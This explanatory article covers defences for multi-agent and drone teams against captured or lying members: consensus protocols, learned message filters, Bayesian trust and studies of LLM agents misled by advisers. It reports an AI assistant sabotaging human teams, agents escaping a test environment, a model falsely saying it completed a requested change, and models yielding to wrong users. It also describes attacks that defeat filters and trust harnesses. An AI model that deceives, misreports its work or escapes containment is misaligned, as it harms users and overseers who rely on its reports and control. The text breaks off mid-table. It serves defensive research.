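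A team needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m traitors when messages are unsigned. Each extra traitor also requires another round of messages, in which members relay what they heard in the previous round. In Lamport and colleagues' method, sending one order takes 9 messages for four members and one traitor, 156 for seven members and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten members and three traitors.

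Settling for approximate agreement doesn't reduce the number of members needed. Suppose three generals, one of them a traitor, could reliably agree on a time of attack to within 10 minutes. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A follower who got a time near 1:00 or 2:00 would know what to do. One who got a time in between would copy the other follower, or retreat if the other was also undecided. The three would then have solved the original problem, which is impossible.

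Signatures change the result because followers can prove what the leader told them. B can no longer claim that an honest leader ordered it south, because it has no signed order to show. If a captured leader signs one order for north and another for south, A and B can show each other their copies, see that the leader contradicted itself, and both return to base. Lamport and colleagues found that with unforgeable messages, a solution exists for any number of members, however many are captured. The team still needs one more round of messages than it has captured members. Otherwise a captured drone could show a contradictory order to one teammate too late for that teammate to warn the rest.

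The method for unsigned messages assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members notice when an expected message is missing. Authentication can show who sent a message, but an enemy that jams the radio can still keep it from arriving.

The two conditions also don't require an order to be wise. A captured leader can order the whole team into an ambush without violating either. Lamport and colleagues suggest combining the members' opinions by majority vote. A few traitors could then change the result only when loyal members were almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. Voting works when all members can judge the same situation, but if only one drone can see the ambush, the majority will be wrong even if there are no traitors.

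### Agreeing on a number

A large team of drones may also need to agree on a number, such as a target's speed, when each drone can receive messages only from its neighbours. In ordinary averaging, each drone repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If one captured drone keeps sending the same number, the whole team can eventually settle on that number.

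LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a method in which each drone ignores the most extreme values it hears. The designer picks F, the largest number of captured drones that the method should tolerate. In each round, a drone does the following:

1. It looks at the neighbours' values that are above its own and discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
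2. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
3. It averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose four honest drones estimate a convoy's speed at 40, 42, 44 and 46 km/h, and a captured fifth drone always reports 100. All five can hear each other, F is 1, and the drones give equal weight to the values they keep. Without the filter, the honest drones would all move to 54.4 in the first round. With it, the drone at 40 discards the 100 and averages the rest to get 43. The drone at 42 discards 100 and 40 and averages 42, 44 and 46 to get 44. The other two also get 44. In the next round, the lowest estimate rises to 43.75, and the honest drones gradually settle at 44.

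The honest drones' average was 43, so the lie still had some effect. A less extreme lie would have worked slightly better. If the captured drone had always reported 46, the team would have settled at about 44.2. The method guarantees that honest drones' values stay between the lowest and highest values they started with, but it doesn't identify the captured drone or completely remove its influence. LeBlanc and colleagues note that the guarantee is enough when any value in that range would be acceptable, as with several working sensors that give similar readings. If the honest estimates had run from 10 to 80, the captured drone would have had far more room to mislead the team.

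The filter can also discard the best information. Three of the honest drones ignored the reading of 40 in the first round, although the drone that reported it may have had the clearest view.

LeBlanc and colleagues distinguish a malicious member, which sends the same false value to all its neighbours, from a Byzantine one, which may send each neighbour a different value. A drone that can only broadcast usually has to send all its neighbours the same value, because they hear the same transmission. A drone with a separate link to each neighbour has more freedom to deceive.

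The network also needs enough links between groups of drones. Engineers often measure a network by how many members an enemy would have to remove to cut it in two, but a high number doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose there are two groups of four drones, with every drone linked to the other three in its group and to one drone in the other group. An enemy would have to remove four drones to cut this network in two. If one group starts at 40, the other starts at 60, and F is 1, each drone at 40 receives a single 60 and discards it because it is the highest value above its own. Each drone at 60 discards the single 40 it receives. The groups never agree, even though no drone has been captured. If each drone had two links to the other group, it would keep one outside value and the groups would move closer together.

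This network lacks a property that LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. The slide set *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems* defines it with two numbers, r and s. In any two separate groups of drones, at least s drones must each hear from at least r drones outside their own group. To tolerate F malicious drones anywhere in the network, both numbers have to be F + 1. The drones must keep enough of these links as they fly, which limits how far the team can spread out.

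Lamport and colleagues' warning about informal reasoning applies to this method too. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) presents a machine-checked version of the proof. The researchers found imprecise wording in the original main theorem and several missing steps in the argument.

### Filters that learn what honest messages look like

Teams trained by reinforcement learning often send each other lists of numbers whose meaning developed during training, so a drone can't sensibly discard the "highest" list. Researchers have instead trained filters to recognise suspicious messages, partly in response to the selfish agent described earlier, which learned to mislead a trusting team.

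Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, used the fact that agents close to each other should see related things. They trained a statistical model of how closely nearby agents' messages should match, given the agents' positions. The receiver then compares three explanations for each message:

- The sender is telling the truth, so its message fits the others as expected.
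- The sender is telling a plausible lie. The message describes something an agent could see, but it is unrelated to what is around the sender.
- The sender is telling an implausible lie that doesn't resemble any normal observation.

The receiver uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the sender is truthful, then multiplies the message's influence by that probability. A message with a 10% chance of being truthful therefore has a tenth of its normal effect.

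Mitchell and colleagues tested the filter against four kinds of adversary. A faulty adversary sends errors without any goal. A naive one has learned to manipulate the team but doesn't allow for a filter. A cautious one allows for a possible filter by keeping its messages within the normal range. An omniscient one has trained against the actual filter. In the first experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a photograph and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the honest agents were right when one of the six was an adversary.

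| Filter | No adversary | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | 50.2% |
| Checks each message alone | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Compares messages with each other | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

The omniscient adversary is the same as the naive one when there is no filter to know about. A filter that compared messages with each other nearly eliminated the damage from naive and cautious adversaries. The omniscient adversary still did considerable harm, but much less than when the filter checked each message alone. Its messages had to fit what the honest agents were seeing to pass this filter, which left it fewer useful lies.

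In the second experiment, six agents had to visit every cell of a map. An honest team with the filter had covered 70.4% of the map by the time a perfect team would have finished. When one agent was selfish and naive, coverage was 44.5% without the filter, about the same as for agents moving at random, and 64.9% with it. When the selfish agent had trained to beat the filter, the filter raised coverage only from 52.6% to 56.5%. Mitchell and colleagues also tried taking the median of the neighbours' messages, but this reduced an entirely honest team's coverage to 50.9% because it discarded most of the useful information along with the extremes.

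Their filter also depends on an assumed maximum number of adversaries. In a team of eight with two cautious adversaries, the honest agents were right 74.8% of the time when the filter allowed for two, but only 57.8% when it allowed for one. With one adversary, allowing for three instead of one lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76.8% to 75.1%.

### Repairing a message or limiting its effect

An agent that gives a false message less weight still lacks the true information the message replaced. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tried to recover that information in two stages. A detector estimates the chance that each message is malicious. If it flags a message, a second network tries to reconstruct the original. The researchers trained both networks on examples in which they knew which messages the attacker had altered and what the originals were.

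The attack and the filter were tested on three existing methods of communication. In a game where predators had to cooperate to catch prey, the attack lowered the team's score by 40% in one version and 33% in another, and the filter brought it back close to normal. In an easy traffic task, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and rose to 96.4% with the filter. In a harder traffic task, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2%, but the margins of error were too large to be sure that the filter helped.

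The attacker in these tests had not adapted to the filter. When Xue and colleagues kept the filter fixed and retrained the attacker against it, the predators' scores fell again, by about 30% and 20%. They then trained attackers and filters in turn, so that each new filter faced a mixture of earlier attacks. The resulting filters scored about 2% to 11% better than a single filter across the tasks, a modest gain compared with the losses a retrained attacker could cause.

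Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) object to reconstruction in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*. They argue that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't already know, so if an attacker replaces it entirely, the receiver may have nothing left to rebuild it from. Xue and colleagues' attacker mixed its changes into the original message and lost reward for changing it too much, which probably made reconstruction easier.

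Yu and colleagues' own method, first released in 2023, limits how far each message can change the receiver's final choice. The agent gives every available action a score based on what it has seen itself. Each message then adds to or subtracts from those scores, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1:

total score = score from own observations + Σ (weight of message × score from message)

Suppose a drone's own observations give north a score of 1 and south 0.5. An honest teammate's message adds 1 to north, and a captured teammate's message adds 3 to south. If the drone gives both messages full weight, south leads by 3.5 to 2, and the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities gives an 82% chance of going south. If the drone gives the false message a weight of 0.1, north leads by 2 to 0.8 and the chance of going south falls to 23%.

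A separate network sets the weights by comparing each message with what the agent has seen and remembers. If a message reports a target at a place the agent has just searched and found empty, the agent has good reason to discount it. The researchers trained this network to rate messages by usefulness. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference, whether or not the message was true.

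Yu and colleagues tested the method with five agents on three tasks against four kinds of attack, and it performed best overall. A rival method that followed the consensus of several sets of messages resisted some attacks but did badly even without an attacker, because it ignored information that only one teammate had. Yu and colleagues' method has a milder form of this weakness and becomes less reliable when each message carries unique information. Their tests altered messages at random with a fixed probability, so they don't show how the method would handle a captured teammate that stayed honest until a lie would do the most harm.

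### Lying at the worst possible moment

Recent work on attacks has focused on when to attack and which agent to target. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) calculate how strongly a small change to each incoming message would affect each agent's choice of action. The attacker alters only the most influential messages to the most sensitive agent, and only when that agent's sensitivity exceeds a threshold. It can also push the agent towards the action the agent rates worst, since simply changing the action may do no harm.

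This attack was the most damaging in half of the 30 scenarios tested, and in those it improved on earlier attacks by 42% on average. Some teams performed better under attack, which suggests that they were poorly trained. The attacker knew everything about its victim and altered messages in transit. Requiring valid signatures would prevent such tampering, but a captured drone could use similar calculations to choose its own lies. If all the drones ran the same program, the captured drone would have a copy of the victim's, but it would still have to guess what the victim could currently see.

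Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that the most dangerous lies may be small ones sent when a team changes its plan, hands over a task or reassigns roles. For example, a captured drone could tell one teammate that the eastern sector is already covered and tell the drone responsible for that sector to move west. Both messages are plausible and both drones act sensibly on what they know, but the east is left unwatched. Imani and Lan conclude that designers should test whether the team as a whole stays safe, since every drone may pass its own checks while the plan fails. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown how often such attacks would succeed.

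A system that watches the whole team over time might notice such a pattern. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) tested language models in this role on records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, playing 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant helped for the first 10 rounds and then tried to make the team fail. The models were given the players' chat, choices and how much they trusted each other, but not the questions. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models were also given the correct answers, which would have made the task much easier.

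When shown ten rounds at a time, half of them hostile, OpenAI's o3 classified 82.0% correctly and GPT-4.1 81.2%, while GPT-4o did no better than chance. When shown a single round, every model without extra training always judged the assistant helpful. After training on 50 examples, GPT-4.1-mini flagged all the hostile rounds but also some helpful ones, apparently 17.8% of them. Musaffar and colleagues therefore counted an assistant as hostile only after several flagged rounds. Accuracy was highest, at about 78%, when they required three.

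That threshold would be risky over a longer mission. If false alarms are independent and occur in 17.8% of rounds, an honest assistant has about a 26% chance of being flagged three times within ten rounds and an 85% chance within 25. Counting only recent flags would reduce the problem. The models may also have relied partly on the players' falling trust, in which case their flags reflected suspicions the players already had. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do better. However, the hostile assistant had not trained to evade them, and Musaffar and colleagues offer no guarantee against one that had.

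### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it assumes | Communication needed | How a well-informed adversary can still win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and challenges | Keys stay secret | A little extra data, plus an exchange for each challenge | Capture a drone with its key and sign false messages |
| Agreement with unsigned messages | Fewer than a third of members are traitors, and messages get through | Rises steeply with the number of traitors | Send everyone the same bad order |
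| Agreement with signed messages | Nobody can forge a signature, and messages get through | One more round than there are traitors | Send everyone the same bad order |
| Resilient averaging | At most F captured members and a robust network | One number to each neighbour per round | Shift the result within the range of honest values |
| Learned filters | Honest messages overlap, or attacks resemble those in training | Normal messages, sometimes with positions | Train against the filter and imitate honest messages |
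| Language-model observer | Hostility shows over several rounds | A record of the whole team's activity | Behave well until one decisive lie |

Several of these defences assume a limit on the number of captured members, and that assumption is safest when captures are independent. Suppose a team of seven drones can tolerate two traitors, and the enemy has a 5% chance of capturing any given drone. If the captures are independent, the chance of three or more is about 0.4%. If a shared software flaw instead gives the enemy a 5% chance of taking over all seven at once, the chance of three or more captures is about 13 times as high. Using different software on some drones would reduce this risk but make the team harder to build and maintain.

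Honest allies can also make the same mistake, as when three drones photograph a decoy from the same side. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they used different sensors or looked from different directions.

All the methods that compare members with each other have difficulty with a true report that only one drone could have made. Averaging may discard it, and a learned filter may give it little weight. The team can avoid some of these cases by planning its patrols so that views overlap. If three drones watch each area, two honest ones can outvote a captured one. But a team of six can then watch only two areas at a time instead of six.

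## Forming beliefs when the speaker may be an opponent

An honest scout and a captured one can send the same report. How much the report should change the receiver's mind depends on how likely the sender would be to send it if it were false. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes vigilance similarly, as linking a listener's existing beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to how much the speaker's words should change the listener's beliefs. The learned filters in the previous section applied the same idea to messages between teammates.

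### What one report is worth

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy is in the north and an 80% chance that it is in the south. A scout then reports "north". The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the scout is honest and knows where the enemy is. Otherwise the enemy controls the scout and makes it say "north" every time.

If the enemy is in the north, the scout will say "north" whether it is honest or captured. If the enemy is in the south, only a captured scout will say "north", so the chance of hearing it is 20%. Bayes' rule gives:

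chance of north = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2 / 0.36 ≈ 0.56

The report is five times as likely if true as if false, so the odds on the north rise from 1:4 to 5:4.

The report is less likely to be true than the scout's 80% chance of being honest suggests, because the north seemed unlikely beforehand. The report should also make the agent trust the scout less. An honest scout had only a 20% chance of saying "north" and a captured one was certain to, so the chance that the scout is honest falls from 80% to 44%.

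The table shows how the agent's belief depends on its trust in the scouts. The last column assumes a second scout that the enemy would have had to capture separately.

| Chance that each scout is honest | Chance of north after one "north" | After a second, independent "north" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 86% |
| 95% | 83% | 99% |

What the scout does when it isn't honest matters as much as how often that happens. Suppose the 20% risk is that a broken sensor makes the scout pick north or south at random. The scout would say "north" 90% of the time if the enemy were there and 10% of the time if not, so the report would be nine times as likely if true. The agent's belief would rise to 69% instead of 56%.

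A report of "south" is stronger evidence from a scout that may have been captured than from one with an unreliable sensor. The scout with the unreliable sensor might say "south" by mistake, which leaves about a 3% chance that the enemy is in the north. A captured scout never says "south", so the report must come from a scout that hasn't been captured, and the agent can be sure the enemy is in the south. A statement against the speaker's supposed interest is therefore strong evidence, but only if the agent is right about that interest. An enemy that knew the agent reasoned this way could have a captured scout say "south" whenever it wanted the agent to stop watching the north.

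### Reports that only look independent

If the same scout says "north" again, the agent should stay at 56%, because an honest scout and a captured one are equally likely to repeat their report. A second scout's report raises the chance to 86% only if the second scout made its own observation and is no more likely to have been captured if the first one was.

Often the agent can't tell whether the second scout saw anything itself or is passing on the first scout's report in its own words. If the second scout is only repeating the first, an agent that counts both reports will become 86% confident when it should have stayed at 56%. Counting the same report from a third scout will bring it to 97%, even though the only source is one scout that is more likely captured than honest.

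An agent that suspects relaying can allow for it. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the second scout is only repeating the first. If the enemy is in the south and the first scout has lied, the chance that the second also says "north" is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

The second report is then only 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 times as likely if true, and the agent's belief rises to 68%.

It would be better to find out whether the reports share a source. The agent can ask each scout what it observed itself, when and from where. A scout relaying a report can also attach the original signed message, so that the receiver can see when two reports come from one source and count them once. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) includes technical systems for tracking provenance (where a claim came from) among the supports that trustworthy AI agents need.

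### Claims that pass through a tool

A claim can also seem better supported than it is because of how it reached the agent. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes an agent that asks a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool is another language model, which replies "high risk". The agent's program stores the reply as a tool result, just as it would store a database reading, and the agent then treats it as something it has observed, although neither the agent nor the tool has looked at anything new.

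Their rule is that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has independently validated. They sort tools into three classes:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the outside world.
- Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations in a fixed way.
- Generators, such as language models, produce new statements.

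The outputs of observers and computations can count as observations, but a generator's output can't. An analysis written by one agent doesn't become an observation when a second agent declares it correct. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that a better model would not solve the problem, because the program would still mislabel the output.

Bayes' rule leads to much the same conclusion. If the second model has only the claim to go on and would endorse it whether or not it was true, the endorsement has a strength of 1 and should not change the agent's belief. A fabricated report of a fuel shortage is no more likely to be true because a "logistics expert" has summarised it.

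The argument comes from a position paper without experiments, and its rule is too strict in some cases. A second model may detect a contradiction or a programming error that the first one missed, so its endorsement can be evidence even if it has observed nothing new. If it endorses 90% of sound analyses and 60% of unsound ones, its endorsement has a strength of 1.5 (90/60), which is weak support.

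The three classes also don't show whether an opponent controls what an observer tool reads. A search tool can accurately report that a web page announces a company's bankruptcy, but the agent has observed only the announcement. An agent therefore needs to record who first made a claim as well as which tool delivered it.

### Six models and a persuasive adviser

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents weigh advice from a source whose aims they don't know. The idea came from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment. One agent had just reasoned against attacking outside systems, but an unauthenticated "go" message swayed it.

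They tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 on three kinds of task:

- In web navigation, the agent followed links between real websites, presented to it as text, to find a safe download of a video game demo. Some links led to viruses.
- In online commerce, it chose the best of four real listings for the same item while avoiding a scam.
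- In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one fixed an existing security flaw properly, and the agent could not run the code.

GPT-5 played the adviser. It had the right answer and wrote one or two sentences at each step, arguing for or against that choice. The agent was told that the suggestion came from an outside adviser but not what the adviser's goal was. In one task, the malicious adviser recommended a 1969 Camaro convertible priced at half as much as similar cars, arguing that the buyer would save more than $40,000. The benevolent adviser warned that the same car was suspiciously cheap.

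| Task | Solved with no advice | With malicious advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered the solve rate by 40.6 percentage points on average. In online commerce, the agents did slightly worse than if they had picked listings at random. Gemini's solve rate fell the least, by 27.8 points, and DeepSeek's fell the most, by 48.3. Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving 75% of the web tasks to solving none, but lost only 10 points in code merging. Agents that did well without advice were not clearly better at resisting bad advice, though 18 combinations of model and task are too few to rule out a moderate link.

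The models then rated the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for good advice, and every model rated good advice higher on average. So the models could usually identify bad advice, but they often followed it anyway.

Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, perhaps because training rewards models for satisfying users. They did not test that explanation, and the instructions might also explain it. The agents had to reply with only a letter or a number, so a model that didn't reason before answering had no opportunity to evaluate the advice unless it was asked for a rating. The researchers also described the web task as a game, which might have made some models less careful. Grok had refused to continue with one web task on copyright grounds until they added that description.

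The study measures what the agents did with and without advice. This is an advantage over the bargaining experiments, where the credulity scores came from another model's reading of the conversation. But all six models faced the same 24 situations, with only four web tasks and ten of each of the other two kinds.

### How the vigilance harness works

A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its output. Robinson and colleagues built one that keeps an adviser's arguments away from the part of the system that makes decisions. It sends the model three separate queries. In the first, the model extracts the action the adviser recommends. In the second, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's message. In the third, it chooses an action as if there were no adviser.

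The harness keeps two numbers between 0 and 1. Trust, written λ, is its current estimate of how useful the adviser is. Skill, written τ, is a fixed estimate of how well the agent does alone. The harness first turns the rating, v, into the likelihood of that rating from a benevolent or a malicious adviser:

likelihood if benevolent = (1 + v) / 2

likelihood if malicious = 1 − (1 + v) / 2

A rating of +0.6 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the harness treats it as four times as likely to come from a benevolent adviser. It then applies Bayes' rule to its existing trust:

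P = (likelihood if benevolent × λ) / [likelihood if benevolent × λ + likelihood if malicious × (1 − λ)]

It doesn't move all the way to P. The size of the step depends on how extreme the rating is and on a constant, α:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

Finally, it gives each possible action a score and takes the highest:

score = τ (if the agent would choose it alone) + λ (if the adviser recommends it)

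If both point to the same action, the agent takes it. If they differ, it follows the adviser only when trust exceeds skill.

Suppose trust starts at 0.5, skill is 0.7 and α is 0.5, and the adviser always recommends something other than the agent's own choice. The adviser gives three good suggestions and then a bad one:

| Message | Rating | P | New trust | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
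| 1 | +0.6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | Follows its own choice |
| 2 | +0.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 | Follows its own choice |
| 3 | +0.6 | 0.89 | 0.73 | Follows the advice |
| 4 | −0.6 | 0.41 | 0.64 | Follows its own choice |

The agent ignores the fourth message because the low rating brings trust back below 0.7. If the model had wrongly rated the bad suggestion +0.6, trust would have risen to 0.79 and the agent would have followed the fourth message.

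An adviser can defeat the harness by building trust first, even when every rating is correct. After five good suggestions, trust reaches 0.83. A sixth message rated −0.6 lowers it only to 0.75, so the agent follows the advice despite having rated it harmful. A designer could prevent this by making the agent reject any advised action it rates negatively, however much it trusts the adviser.

The harness also raises trust after every good suggestion, even though an enemy trying to gain trust might at first make good suggestions as often as a friend would.

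### What the harness gains and costs

Robinson and colleagues set each model's skill to its estimated success rate without advice. They also tested a simpler remedy, a warning in the instructions that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative.

| Method | Solved with malicious advice | Solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
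| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The harness raised the solve rate under malicious advice by 36.4 points, about twice as much as the warning did. In code merging, the warning made almost no difference. But the harness lowered the solve rate under good advice by 17.2 points. Robinson and colleagues say the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice, but by their own averages it keeps less than 3 of the 20 points that good advice had added.

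On these averages, the harness does better than ignoring the adviser only if more than about 61% of advisers are benevolent. Above about 68%, the agent would do better with no protection. The harness is therefore the best choice only in a narrow range, and the limits of that range are uncertain because there were so few tasks.

The equations explain much of the loss. In online commerce and code merging, the agent makes one decision per task, so trust can change only once. Trust starts at 0.5 and α is 0.5, so a positive rating v raises trust to 0.5 + 0.25v², which can't exceed 0.75. An agent with a skill of 0.7 therefore follows its first piece of advice only if the rating is above about 0.89, and an agent with a skill of 0.8 never follows it.

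The researchers' tests with other values of skill fit this explanation. With skill set to 0.8, agents did about as well in these two tasks as they had with no adviser. They solved none under malicious advice when skill was set to 0.2, because one bad rating can't push trust below 0.25.

Setting skill to 0.5 makes the agent follow its first piece of advice whenever the rating is positive. Across the two tasks, agents with this setting solved 57% under malicious advice and 97% under good advice. When skill matched their estimated ability, they solved 65% and 78%. If good and malicious advisers were equally common, agents using 0.5 would solve about five percentage points more on average.

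Web navigation gave the opposite result. With skill at 0.5, agents solved 46% of the tasks under malicious advice and 33% under good advice, compared with 79% with no adviser. The models had rated even good advice there at 0.05 on average, probably because every website looked dangerous.

The harness depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the models were worse at recognising harmful moves than in the other tasks, and under malicious advice the simple warning worked better than the harness. Before relying on such a harness, a designer should check how well the model rates actions in its intended task.

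### Telling correction from manipulation

Refusing to change its mind protects an agent from being misled but also prevents it from being corrected. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this problem in seven models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Ministral 3.

They first found questions that each model consistently answered correctly and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the demand or name a textbook, but never gave an argument.

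The researchers borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of cases in which the agent gives way to a user who is right, and F the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An agent that gives way to 84% of users who are right and 16% of those who are wrong has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. An agent that gives way to 50% and 2.3% of them, respectively, also has a sensitivity of 2, but its bias is 1. The second agent gives way less often but is no better at telling right users from wrong ones.

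The two GPT-6 models gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations and had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek and the Ministral models gave way to a wrong user more than half the time and had sensitivities below 0.9. Llama gave way in at least 96% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong.

When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models were more likely to give way than when the user simply disagreed, and four of them were worse at telling whether the user was right. The second result is surprising because the user named real textbooks when right and invented ones when wrong, so a model that recognised the standard works could have used them to decide. More forceful wording had little effect, though it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way.

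Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to re-check their answer when challenged, and to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. With this instruction, Llama gave way to wrong users who claimed expertise 11% of the time instead of 97%. But it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections from such users, down from 99%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often users are wrong:

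| Share of challenges that are wrong | Llama's error rate without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 52% |
| 50% | 49% | 37% |
| 80% | 78% | 21% |

The instruction reduces errors only when more than about 41% of challenges are wrong. GPT-6 Luna also kept its answer more often when challenged, but got no better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, and the smallest Ministral barely changed. The users in this study never offered anything the models could check, so the instruction might work better when users do.

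In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. A model that gave up correct answers under pressure could still follow a clear rule about which source to trust. An agent that handles money or weapons is therefore safer if its important actions depend on a check outside the conversation rather than on the model's judgement of the speaker.

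The two smaller Ministral models did worse. The smallest sometimes made the change without verification, mostly after the user claimed authority. The middle one rarely made unverified changes, but it refused half of verified users, and in another fifth of verified requests it said it had made the change when it hadn't. It would still have scored well on a security test that counted only unauthorised changes.

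### Sceptical sellers and suspicious partners

An agent can avoid blanket suspicion by working out when the speaker would lose little by deceiving it. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models a buyer whose choices reveal information. The buyer first takes either an apple or an orange, and walking to the fruit reduces its payoff. The seller watches, guesses which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances to them.

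Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9. A buyer who thinks only about the first round takes the orange only if it is worth more than 9, so taking it reveals a very strong preference for oranges, and the seller would then charge a high price for them. A more cunning buyer takes the nearby apple even if it strongly prefers oranges, and gets a cheaper orange in the second round.

A seller who expects this trick learns nothing when the buyer takes the apple, so it sets its prices as if it had not seen the choice. If the buyer walks 9 steps for the orange, the seller treats the choice as strong evidence, because walking that far just to bluff would not have been worthwhile. An even more cunning buyer gains little against this seller. The researchers did not program either side to deceive or be sceptical. Both behaviours followed from maximising reward while predicting the other side's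 reasoning.

The same reasoning fails when the other side isn't cunning. A later study, *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024), simulated a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

One kind of sender makes random offers, so refusing achieves nothing. A simple sender starts low, raises its offer after a refusal and lowers it after an acceptance. A cunning sender opens with a fairly generous offer so that it seems random, then offers as little as possible. An unsuspicious receiver takes this sender for a random one, decides that refusing is pointless and accepts every offer.

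The most suspicious receiver knew about the trick and did better against the cunning sender. But it needed five rounds on average to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the unsuspicious receiver. It did worst against the simple sender, which it didn't expect to meet. The simple sender's low opening offers didn't look like the cunning sender's, so the receiver concluded that the sender was random and accepted most of them. It never found out that a refusal would have brought a better offer.

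These are simulations with invented rules, and the receiver failed because its model of the world left out simple senders. A designer can avoid that by having the agent always assign some probability to the other side being simple or honest. The agent can also test its suspicion when little is at stake. Suppose the receiver refuses an offer of 0.1 with ten rounds left to play. It loses 0.1 by refusing. If the sender turns out to be simple and offers 0.2 from then on, the receiver gains an extra 0.1 in each of the ten rounds, or 1 in total, so the test is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10%.

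## When to transmit and when to stay silent

A scout that reports what it has seen helps its team, but the transmission also reveals its presence to anyone listening. Encryption hides the message's content, but an enemy with two receivers can still locate the transmitter. A bargaining agent has a similar problem, because the party it talks to gains from what it reveals. An agent with something true and useful to say must therefore weigh the benefit of saying it against what it would reveal.

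### Asking for a position and revealing one's own

La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, turned this problem into a game. One drone, the pursuer, has 1,000 seconds to come within 25 metres of another, the evader, on a map one kilometre square. Normally neither can see the other. The pursuer can query its control unit for the evader's position at any moment, but the evader then learns the pursuer's position too and shoots at it:

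chance of a hit = 2^(−distance / shooting radius)

With a shooting radius of 50 metres, a query from 50 metres away is fatal half the time, one from 100 metres a quarter of the time, and one from 200 metres about 6% of the time.

Both drones learned by reinforcement learning. The pursuer received a reward of 1,000 for a capture and a penalty of 100 if the evader shot it, with smaller penalties for time, steering and hitting the edge of the map. Queries carried no penalty, so the only risk in making one was being shot. The researchers' SHADOW system trained one network to steer, one to decide when to query and one to predict where the evader had gone since the last sighting. They compared it with fixed rules and three other learning methods over 500 test games. The table omits one of those methods and some of the fixed intervals.

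| When the pursuer queried | Caught the evader | Evader shot it | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.4% | – | 81.6% |
| At random, more often when a hit was less likely | 2.0% | 98.0% | 0% |
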